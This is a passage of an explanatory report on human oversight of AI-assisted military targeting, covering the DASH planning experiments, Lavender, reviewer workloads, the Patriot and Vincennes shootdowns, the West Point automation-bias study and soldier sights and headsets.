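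Ohlund said his team "didn't observe hallucinations" this time, but he warned that language models might still make mistakes with military jargon. The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused the bad plans in DASH 2. Staff announced its effects themselves, for instance by declaring an airfield closed, so the 97% score is weak evidence that the software had learned to handle clouds. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

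Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Writing such plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and its errors were independent, about 67% of plans would get through all 13 steps without a mistake.

In the next experiment, in May 2026, software combined the steps of identifying objects, matching weapons or other resources to them and writing plans. *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026) quotes a captain as saying that his team now completed five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. This is one officer's impression, and Ohlund said the analysis of the data was still under way. Another DASH, with a Space Force officer in charge of the crew, finished by early September. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization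 in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

### Gospel and Lavender

The most heated argument about how long people spend reviewing a machine's suggestions concerns two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Lavender suggests people as targets, while Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings, according to NoonPost's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026).

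The first press reports said that Lavender produced possible targets and that operators had only seconds to decide on each. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. Citing a later press account from 2024, they say that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before accepting a target, in line with Israel's rules of engagement. They mention this only in a footnote and give no review time of their own, so it remains unclear how long people usually spent reviewing each target.

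The later account is not necessarily more reassuring. Suppose software scores thousands of men on how likely they are to be fighters. With a high cut-off, it lists 500 names, of which 5% are wrong, so the list includes 25 civilians. With a lower cut-off, it lists 2,000 names, of which 20% are wrong, so the list includes 400 civilians. If reviewers take all the time they need and remove three-quarters of the mistakes from the longer list, 100 civilians remain, four times as many as on the shorter list before any review. Whoever sets the cut-off can therefore affect more lives than the people who check the names, and may do so months before the first strike.

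### How much time a reviewer has

The more suggestions a system makes, the less attention reviewers can give each one. If 20 reviewers work for eight hours on 1,000 nominations, with no breaks, meetings or computer trouble, they have 20 × 8 × 60 = 9,600 minutes, or 9.6 minutes for each nomination. If three people must check each nomination, perhaps an image analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer, each check can take 3.2 minutes.

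In 3.2 minutes, an analyst can compare the latest satellite image with an older one but doesn't have time to send a drone for another look. If better software raises the number of target nominations to 5,000 and the staff stays the same, analysts will have 38 seconds for each check.

Reviewers need not spend the average time on every target. If one person checks each nomination and 900 of them are easy, such as warships at sea, reviewers might spend four minutes on each of those and still have an hour for each of the other 100. But they would need to know which cases are hard, and the school in Minab could have looked easy because its record was outdated.

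A commander can also set the review time first and work out from it how many targets the staff can review. If each of the three checks should take 20 minutes, every target needs an hour of staff time, and 20 people can review 160 targets in an eight-hour day. To strike more, the commander has to find more reviewers or accept shorter checks.

The example's 1,000 nominations happen to match the number of targets on the first day in Iran, but the example is not an estimate of how those targets were reviewed, because the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed them or when. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality", and the example shows why that worry is reasonable.

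### What the officer does not see

More time would not help an officer consider a target or option that the system does not show. In DASH 2, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At one minute each, a person would need five hours to read the options for one problem. The systems therefore ranked the options according to the situation and the commander's intent (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). An officer who looks at only the top three relies on the ranking to rule out the other 297.

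Suppose the launcher in the valley is parked near a farmhouse and two aircraft can attack it. A fighter can arrive in six minutes, but its large bomb would put an estimated four civilians at risk. A drone would take 20 minutes, but its small missile would put one at risk. The software lists the fighter first if it sorts by time to strike, and the drone first if it sorts by risk to civilians. A hurried officer may approve whichever option is listed first and still believe that the decision was his or her own.

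Sorting by time would make sense if the launcher were about to fire, but not if it were out of rockets. The designer who chose the default order could not know which would be true, so somebody has to be able to change it. Henley's *Capstone 2025* describes an exercise in which operators did this. When they noticed discrepancies in the targets that a tool recommended, they told it what to prioritise, and its recommendations became more accurate as the week went on. The exercise used the same scenario and targets every day, so operators could compare one day's list with the next, an advantage they would not have in a war.

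The facts shown on the screen also affect the review. A reviewer may question a building that nobody has looked at for years if the display gives the age of the last satellite image beside each target, but may not look up the date during a 3.2-minute check if that means opening another window. A classifier's score also looks more convincing when the display hides the second most likely label. A reviewer who sees only "Rocket launcher, 0.52" cannot tell that "logging truck" scored 0.45.

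Armed forces can measure how strongly a display affects people's choices. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) describes a June 2025 experiment in which the Air Force had staff make plans without relying on a Maven application, then compared those plans side by side with the application's recommendations. The article reports differences but no numbers. A further test could show two groups of officers the same target and options, with the options listed in a different order for each group. If the groups chose differently, the order would have influenced their decisions.

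## When a human check improves the decision

An officer who reviews a machine's proposals can go wrong by approving a bad one or rejecting a good one. Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means following it less than that. A single mistake does not prove either, because someone who sensibly follows advice that is right 99 times out of 100 will still occasionally follow it with disastrous results.

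Automation bias includes errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records were vulnerable to errors of omission. The best-known errors of commission come from air defence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, appeared on the crew's screen and seemed to be coming straight at them. The Patriot sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and hit the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator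 instantly.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, describes several things that had gone wrong before that minute began. The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, based on the many types available worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

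A human was in the loop, but the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". The case fits a distinction made by Kahn and colleagues, who fault the organisation rather than the operator's psychology when an armed force's procedures direct people to trust a machine more than they should. This crew also had almost nothing to check the machine against.

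After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked for the Army on the aftermath, describes how this arrangement failed in April.

Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 nearby. The Register (2004) reported that the jet's pilot, Nathan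 White, was on his way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the commanders had added a human check, and an officer then accidentally removed it with an order whose effect depended on a setting he had overlooked, so this is not a textbook case of automation bias.

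Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were friendly fire, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that the Patriots had stopped eight of them and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, so the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Both rates can be correct because friendly flights outnumbered the enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for airspace with many friendly aircraft.

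### USS Vincennes

The opposite failure had happened 15 years earlier, with the US Navy's Aegis system. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. They sent radio warnings, got no answer, and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

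The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but men in the ship's combat centre reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgment.

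Aegis seems to have given the crew that shot down Flight 655 correct altitudes and codes, and left them to work out what the aircraft was. The crew expected an attack and misread or ignored data that did not fit, but they do not appear to have distrusted the computer as such. Their decision was wrong even though the machine's data were right and they had several times as long as the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado. A rule requiring a person to decide would not have saved anyone on Flight 655, because people already made that decision.

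### What the West Point experiment found

Two disasters 15 years apart cannot show how often people make either mistake. To measure that, researchers have to give many people the same task and control the advice they receive. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Each person judged whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first practised five times, with no time limit, and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten real rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually saw advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and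 whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The authors interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgment among people who know a lot. However, a switch is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these rates alone don't show who judged well. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group also depends on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

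In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group.

These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they got it. They cover only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer by eye, and appear to include every such round with AI advice, right or wrong. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds and the public in 143 of 1,592. But about half the advice was right, so only about 258 of the cadets' rounds and 796 of the public's had wrong advice. In those rounds, the cadets followed the advice about 7.8% of the time and the public about 18%. The paper's own estimates for wrong-advice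 rounds, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, are 8.3% and 18.2%. Either way, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion is far more common than bias. This is much less convincing, because the researchers counted everyone who did not change their answer, which seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to change. The cadets' figure comes from 229 trials, which would be 89% of the roughly 258 in which the advice was right. But the cadets got 77% of their practice aircraft right, so most of them probably agreed with correct advice before they saw it.

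There are other reasons for caution. The cadets were volunteers, about 23 years old on average, who took a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit and were not under fire. The public had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores, but it cannot show whether the cadets did better because of their training, the kind of person West Point admits, or how seriously they took the task. The test also could not measure errors of omission.

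Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although both kinds of adviser in the experiment were right about half the time. The researchers treat this difference as a sign of good judgment, which it would be if the description were true. The result should worry anyone who buys these systems, because officers who have learned to rely on test results will be misled if the tests are poor or if conditions have changed since.

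Evidence from serving personnel is thinner. Kahn and colleagues describe their paper as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko, including an experiment with US military members, in which respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. These attitudes are encouraging, but they do not show what the same people would do with a missile symbol on the screen and a minute to decide. Serving staff did work with planning software in the Air Force's DASH experiments, but the published results compare human plans with machine plans and do not include the share of machine errors that people caught.

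### When the check is worth its cost

A simple model shows why that share matters. Suppose a machine proposes 100 attacks and a person reviews each one. Three numbers describe the result:

- e is the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong.
- c is the share of those wrong proposals that the reviewer catches.
- r is the share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

If e is 5%, the machine makes 5 wrong proposals and 95 good ones. A reviewer with a c of 60% catches three of the five, so wrong approvals fall from 5 to 2. If r is 10%, the same reviewer also throws out 9.5 of the 95 good proposals. The check prevents three wrongful attacks and loses 9.5 good ones, so it pays only if a wrongful attack is more than 9.5 ÷ 3, or about 3.2, times as bad as a missed one. In general, the break-even ratio is

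(1 − e) × r ÷ (e × c)

Most people would say that killing a busload of civilians is far more than 3.2 times as bad as letting a truck get away. They might say otherwise if the truck is about to launch a rocket at a town, so a commander has to judge the ratio for each operation.

The review also stops helping if a wrongful attack is more than about 43 times as bad as a missed one. It leaves 85.5 good proposals and 2 wrong ones, so above that ratio, attacking the approved targets does more harm than good, and the commander should not attack on this evidence, with or without a reviewer.

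| Situation | e | c | r | Wrong approvals per 100 | Good proposals lost per 100 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 60% | 10% | 2 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Less accurate machine | 20% | 60% | 10% | 8 | 8 | 0.7 |
| More accurate machine | 1% | 60% | 10% | 0.4 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| Tired reviewer | 5% | 20% | 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Suspicious reviewer | 5% | 80% | 30% | 1 | 28.5 | 7.1 |
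| Reviewer with better information | 5% | 80% | 5% | 1 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

All these figures are invented, but the West Point results allow a rough comparison. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets ended up with the right answer in about 69% of the rounds with wrong advice (an estimate of c) and with the wrong answer in about 12% of the rounds with right advice (an estimate of r). Both are close to the first row of the table. The same calculation for the public gives a c of about 34% and an r of about 38%. A reviewer with those rates rejects good advice at least as often as bad, which makes the check worthless. The cadets had less time in these rounds than in practice, so their real figures may be somewhat worse. The gap between the groups still makes sense, because people who can barely tell the aircraft apart can't check a machine that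 does it for them.

The model leaves out the harm caused by delay, which the earlier calculation for a launcher firing at a town included. It also treats every rejection as final. If the reviewer can instead ask for another drone pass, and half of the wrongly rejected proposals come back in time, the loss falls to 4.75 and the break-even ratio to about 1.6.

Adding a second reviewer gives limited extra protection. If both must approve and their mistakes are independent, they catch 84% of the wrong proposals but also reject 19% of the good ones. For every 100 proposals, that prevents 1.2 more wrongful attacks than a single reviewer would, but rejects about 8.6 more good proposals. If both reviewers rely on the same outdated record, as may have happened in Minab, the second may catch no additional errors.

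### Training people to check

To improve its checks, an armed force must raise c more than it raises r, but it is easy to raise both. Suppose instructors frighten students with stories of machine errors and produce the suspicious reviewer in the table. Per 100 proposed attacks, this reviewer stops one more wrongful attack than the reviewer in the first row, but also stops 19 more good ones.

In April 2003, after the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so in practice both c and r were close to 100%. According to Hawley, the Patriots were out of action, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them.

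Training had contributed to the problem. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air. Hawley adds that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army trained its crews less and staffed them with less experienced people because it believed the automatic mode had proved itself. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules.

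The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews how to question the system's classification of a track. This seems more useful than a general warning about automation, because it shows operators what to do when they doubt a classification. But the Army did not make the courses much longer, and Hawley still thought they were too short for such a complex job.

Practice with feedback probably helps too. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who identified all five. Those who had done well had reason to trust their own judgment. This is a correlation and may partly reflect skill, but armed forces could test the effect of feedback cheaply by telling only half of a class how well they score on their own. They could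 test the West Point curriculum in a similar way, by giving half of a group of new officers the course on AI before the experiment and the other half afterwards.

### Displays, information and workload

The Patriot's screen showed the crew the system's conclusion, a symbol for an incoming missile. To question it, they needed information that the symbol did not give, such as which friendly aircraft were due to land. RAF investigators thought that a better picture of the surrounding situation would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with its transponder dead. If so, a working data link would have raised c more than teaching the crew about automation bias. The Defense Science Board found that data did not flow properly between Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft, and that giving operators more control would require new software and displays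 as well as new training.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. On-screen explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A sentence such as "classified as a missile because of its speed and descent" may only make the label more persuasive. It would be more useful to show the operator the aircraft's track next to the approach route to the nearest friendly airfield.

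The West Point test used one promising design, in which people had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A targeting cell could do the same by showing an analyst the image of a vehicle before the classifier's label. The analyst would then do the whole identification, which uses up much of the time the software saves, so a cell might reserve the method for targets near houses or for a random sample.

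A human check also depends on what a person can keep up for hours. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at supervising automation because it demands constant alertness and an up-to-date understanding of events in which they play no part.

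Overload is also a problem. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time and a worse view, so the result does not show which mattered more. It is also reasonable for people with a poor view to rely on the AI if it has a better one.

A more accurate machine may make the human reviewer less effective. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with advice that was always highly accurate than with advice whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut the machine's error rate, e, from 5% to 1%. The reviewer now rarely sees a mistake and relaxes, so the share of mistakes caught, c, falls from 60% to 30%. Wrong approvals still drop, from 2 per 100 to 0.7. But the reviewer now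 prevents only 0.3 wrongful attacks per 100 while blocking 9.9 good ones, and the break-even ratio rises from 3.2 to 33.

At that point a commander could drop the routine check and assign the reviewers to the few proposals where the machine is weakest. Or the commander could try to keep the reviewers alert by planting false targets among the real ones, with a safeguard that stops anyone from attacking the false ones. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The false targets would also let the commander measure c, and planting some targets already known to be sound would let the commander measure r.

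## Displays, sights and headsets that help operators see and aim

Pilots and infantry soldiers often have to judge a target while looking straight at it with a weapon ready to fire, whereas an analyst in a targeting cell can turn away from the screen to check a map or ask a colleague. Helmet displays, computerised sights and headsets help pilots and soldiers see more and miss less often. Many also contain software that does some of the finding, identifying or timing that people used to do.

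### The pilot's helmet

Older fighters project symbols onto a sheet of glass fixed in front of the pilot, who has to point the aircraft's nose at something to see a symbol over it. A helmet-mounted display projects the symbols onto the visor, so they stay in view wherever the pilot looks.

Sensors in the cockpit measure the position and angle of the pilot's helmet. A computer combines these measurements with the aircraft's position and heading to work out which way the pilot is facing. It can then draw a symbol over a distant aircraft that the radar has detected but the pilot cannot yet see. The F-35 fighter also has six infrared cameras around its body. The computer joins their pictures and shows the part the helmet is facing, so a pilot who looks down at night sees the ground below instead of the cockpit floor.

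The pilot aims by turning their head until a mark on the visor is over an enemy aircraft, and the computer points a missile's seeker in the same direction. On the Apache attack helicopter, the gun can turn to follow a crew member's head movements.

Aiming by turning the head is fairly imprecise. If the measured angle is wrong by half a degree, the aim misses an aircraft 5 km away by 44 m. If the pilot's head is turning at 100 degrees a second and the computer lags by a twentieth of a second, the error is 5 degrees, or more than 400 m, so the pilot has to hold still for a moment. The missile's seeker makes up for small errors by locking onto whatever it finds near the line of aim. But a seeker with a 3-degree field of view covers about 260 m at that distance, so two aircraft flying 150 m apart could both fit inside it. The pilot therefore needs the visor to show where the seeker is pointing,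 so that he or she can check it before firing.

The pilot still chooses the target aircraft and decides whether to fire. The helmet mainly saves the time of turning the whole fighter toward it. It does not help the pilot tell friend from enemy at that range, which depends on the radar, the identification equipment and the symbol the computer draws.

### A rifle sight that times the shot

SMASH is a family of computerised rifle sights from the Israeli company Smart Shooter. According to Janes, software draws a box around a possible target in the sight's view, and the shooter locks on by pressing a switch on the front of the rifle. The computer tracks the target and works out where the barrel has to point, including how far ahead of a moving target. The shooter then holds down the trigger. According to We Are The Mighty, the rifle fires only when the barrel lines up with where the target will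 be when the bullet arrives.

This helps against small drones, for example. If a drone crosses at 15 m/s, 150 m away, a bullet averaging 800 m/s takes 0.19 seconds to reach it, and the drone moves 2.8 m in that time. The shooter has to aim almost 3 m ahead of an object perhaps 30 cm wide, and nobody can hold a rifle perfectly still. Suppose the swaying barrel points at the right spot 20% of the time, so a shot fired at a random moment has a 20% chance of hitting. If the computer delays the shot until the barrel crosses that spot, the shot should nearly always hit, without the sight moving the barrel.

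"Nearly always" depends on the drone flying as the computer predicts. If it swerves at 10 m/s² just as the bullet leaves, it will be 18 cm off its predicted path when the bullet arrives, enough to make a shot aimed at its centre miss.

Most published hit rates come from the manufacturer. Smart Shooter claims in its product sheet, *SMASH 3000* (2026), that the sight "ensures a first-round hit" and that fatigue and stress no longer affect accuracy. The company has elsewhere claimed a 95% hit rate, which is excellent but still means one miss in 20 shots. The specification sheet quoted by Task & Purpose gives a lock-on range of 200 m. Calibre Defence reported a trial engagement at 400 m, but its account comes from a press release and the weapon was probably a heavy machine gun.

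In a Dutch trial of the SMASH sight, soldiers shot down every drone at distances of up to 150 m, although most had first seen the sight that morning. The claim appears to come from a company statement in Shephard Media's *Dutch Army tests SMASH counter-UAS solution*. The result suggests that the sight is easy to learn, but a perfect score means little without the number of drones. If there were five, a sight that succeeds only 55% of the time would still have had a 5% chance of hitting them all.

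The US Army has much better data. *Fire Control-Enabled Rifle Sight Tested by US Army* (Ball, 2020) reports a comparison at Aberdeen Proving Ground in which testers fired thousands of rounds. The Army has since bought more of the sights, including a $10 million order in 2026 (Task & Purpose, 2026), which suggests it thinks they work well enough against small drones. Independent public hit rates are hard to find.

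### A simpler sight and its test results

The US Army's new M7 rifle and M250 automatic rifle carry the M157, a sight that measures the distance to the target with a laser, senses the weather, calculates the bullet's path and shows the soldier where to aim. The published list of its parts includes nothing that controls the trigger, so the soldier still decides when to fire.

*Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition and NGSW Fire Control*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, gives results from an October 2023 demonstration. Soldiers rated the sight's usability "below average/failing", and a rifle fitted with it was unlikely to complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The Army made technical changes and tested the weapons again in October 2024. DOT&E found that soldiers then consistently passed their shooting qualification and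 could engage targets at long distances, but they still complained about the sight's ergonomics. Most of the M250s fitted with it also lost their zero, the alignment between sight and barrel.

A computerized sight loses much of its advantage if it loses its zero, the alignment between the sight and where the weapon shoots. If a knock shifts the sight by a twentieth of a degree, bullets land about 26 cm off at 300 m and 52 cm off at 600 m, even if the computer's calculation is accurate. The soldier may also trust the aiming mark more than a plain sight because a computer produced it.

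### Who fires when software picks the moment

With an ordinary rifle, the soldier controls both whether and when to fire by squeezing the trigger. With SMASH, the soldier still decides whether to fire, but a computer times the shot.

Sources describe the same event quite differently. Shephard Media's *Singapore tests Smash rifle fire control system* mentions a "fire block mechanism" in the trigger and grip, which makes it sound as if the soldier fires and the device only prevents bad shots. In a US Army photo caption printed by Fox News, the lock-on functions "fire automatically at its targets".

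Under the US directive, the rifle is semi-autonomous because the soldier selects the target and the directive explicitly allows such a weapon to time the shot. A human is in the loop in the ordinary sense, since the rifle doesn't fire until the soldier locks on and holds the trigger. This arrangement is hard to object to when the target is a drone in an empty sky.

Smart Shooter also advertises the sight for use against people, where the delay before firing matters more. A soldier might lock onto an enemy fighter and hold the trigger for two seconds before the barrel lines up. In that time the fighter may drop his weapon and raise his hands, or a child may run out behind him. The sight will still fire when the barrel lines up unless the soldier releases the trigger, which takes about a quarter of a second. Someone with an ordinary rifle cannot stop a shot in the last quarter-second either.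 But the soldier with the computerised sight decided to fire two seconds earlier, and has to keep checking that the decision is still right while trying to hold the rifle on target.

Suppose two men cross in front of each other and the box jumps from the fighter to the other man. If the soldier does not notice, the rifle fires at a person nobody selected. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, because nobody intended this. If the box jumped a second before the shot, it is reasonable to ask why the soldier kept holding the trigger. If it jumped a tenth of a second before, the soldier could not have reacted, and investigators should ask how often the testers had seen such jumps and whether anyone told the soldier about them.

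The sight can also block an urgent shot, for example if the software cannot track a man running through smoke. Smart Shooter lists a mode in which the device works as a plain aiming dot, but the soldier has to select it in time.

The company advertises an add-on that links the sight to command networks so that it can receive targets from elsewhere. The soldier then locks onto a target that another person or a machine has already picked, which is closer to approving a target than to choosing one.

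### The headset that made soldiers shoot worse

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was the Army's first attempt at a mixed-reality headset, which lays computer graphics over the wearer's view of the real world. Microsoft built it from its HoloLens goggles. It had thermal and low-light cameras, a compass, a radio and a small computer worn on the body. The display could show a map, data from other soldiers and the picture from a thermal sight on the wearer's rifle, so in principle a soldier could aim without putting an eye to the weapon.

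In May and June 2022, the Army tested IVAS at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. An infantry company ran two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its existing equipment, and soldiers used both on three live-fire ranges, by day and night. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports that the company was more successful in its missions with its existing equipment. Soldiers also hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with IVAS on the range where they moved in pairs and covered each other.

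Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, eyestrain, headache or nausea. More than 80% of those who felt discomfort did so in under three hours (Stars and Stripes, 2022). If the two sources count the same people, at least 40% of all soldiers had symptoms within three hours, on missions that lasted three days. Soldiers also complained of poor low-light performance, limited peripheral vision and difficulty telling friend from foe. Some worried that the display's glow could give away their position from far off, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's HoloLens headsets are giving US Army testers nausea*.

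The soldiers' familiarity with their old night-vision goggles may explain part of the gap, and a single mission with the old equipment is a small sample. But the shooting results and the symptoms both indicate that that version of the device worsened the sight and aim it was meant to improve.

Microsoft then designed an improved version. DOT&E later reported that the Army cancelled the new version's operational assessment in April 2025 and stopped the whole headset line, so nobody knows how well it would have performed. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), puts the cost at an estimated $1.8 billion. The Army will put nearly 10,000 headsets into storage. The cost comes to about $180,000 per headset, though the money also paid for development.

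### The current programme

The replacement, Soldier Borne Mission Command, is still at the prototype stage. UploadVR's *The US Army Will Test Hundreds Of Anduril & Rivet AR Headsets* reports that the main 2025 awards were $159 million to Anduril, a defence company, and $195 million to Rivet, a start-up building thick smart glasses. Elbit Systems of America is also taking part. Rivet's chief executive said in Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026) that the company has delivered its first 70 prototypes.

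Anduril's first design is a pair of glasses with a bar of night sensors that folds down over them. An executive quoted in DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) said that the display weighs about 110 grams and that some functions that took 21 button presses now take two. These changes address complaints about IVAS. He also said that the design was not right for night use, so the company is building another with displays closer to the eye and, it says, a field of view about 70% wider than current night-vision systems have.

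Army Rangers tried the first version in the summer of 2026, but Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote their comments. The company plans to deliver 170 of the new prototypes. Testing is due to begin in early 2027, and a production contract could follow in fiscal 2028. Neither company has published results comparable to those from 2022, so there is no good evidence yet that soldiers shoot better or feel less sick with the new devices.

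Rivet and Anduril both want their displays to do more than improve eyesight. Rivet's chief executive imagines a soldier telling a drone in ordinary speech to circle over a hill and send back video. Anduril's software will automatically recognise threats such as enemy trucks and artillery, according to РБК-Україна's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, a Ukrainian article that relays MIT Technology Review. The article also says former soldiers and analysts at the think tank RAND fear overload, because someone listening to a radio, reading graphics and watching the surroundings may lose concentration.

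### Whether a label informs the soldier or decides for them

*Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025) classifies augmented-reality displays as sensory augmentation and AI decision-support software as cognitive augmentation. A headset that shows an operator a figure in the dark and marks it with a red icon provides both. How much weight the operator should give the icon depends on its source.

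An icon in a soldier's headset may come from another soldier who marked the figure a moment ago and may have had a better view. Levesque and Binsch have studied this kind of hand-off between riflemen in Canadian and Dutch research programmes. The icon may also come from a classifier using the headset's own camera. A blue icon usually comes from a friendly soldier's own radio, which is strong evidence that the figure is friendly. A missing blue icon proves very little, because radios break. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had also received no reply from the aircraft.

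In the last case, the label may add less than it seems to. If the camera spreads 640 pixels across a 40-degree view, a person 50 m away is about nine pixels wide and 33 tall, so the wearer may be able to see a rifle. At 300 m the same person is one or two pixels wide and five or six tall, which is too small for anyone to see a rifle. The software works from the same pixels, although it may get a little more information from how the figure moves. At 50 m the soldier can check the label against what they see, but at 300 m a soldier who fires because the icon is red is relying on the label instead of identifying the target.

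A label can also be correct but appear in the wrong place. If the headset's compass is off by 2 degrees, an icon drawn from map coordinates appears 3.5 m to one side at 100 m and more than 10 m at 300 m. If the position is ten seconds old, a person walking at a normal pace has moved 15 m. Either error could put a fighter's red icon over a farmer standing nearby.

In a set of US Army research slides, *Opportunistic Sensing of Human Autonomy Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, Tweedell (2022) warns that target recognition for small arms can also fail when enemies change their appearance or tactics. A soldier who relies on the icons may then overlook an enemy not marked with one.

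Studies of such displays have mostly tested whether they make soldiers more effective. *Assisted engagement for soldiers could be a game changer* (2017), an account by the contractor Cohort, says a four-year British programme that included a simulation found the technology could significantly increase soldiers' success in defeating targets. The public summary of the 2022 IVAS test includes soldiers' complaints about telling friend from foe, but not how often they shot at the wrong target. That number may be in the 79-page report, which the Army restricted.

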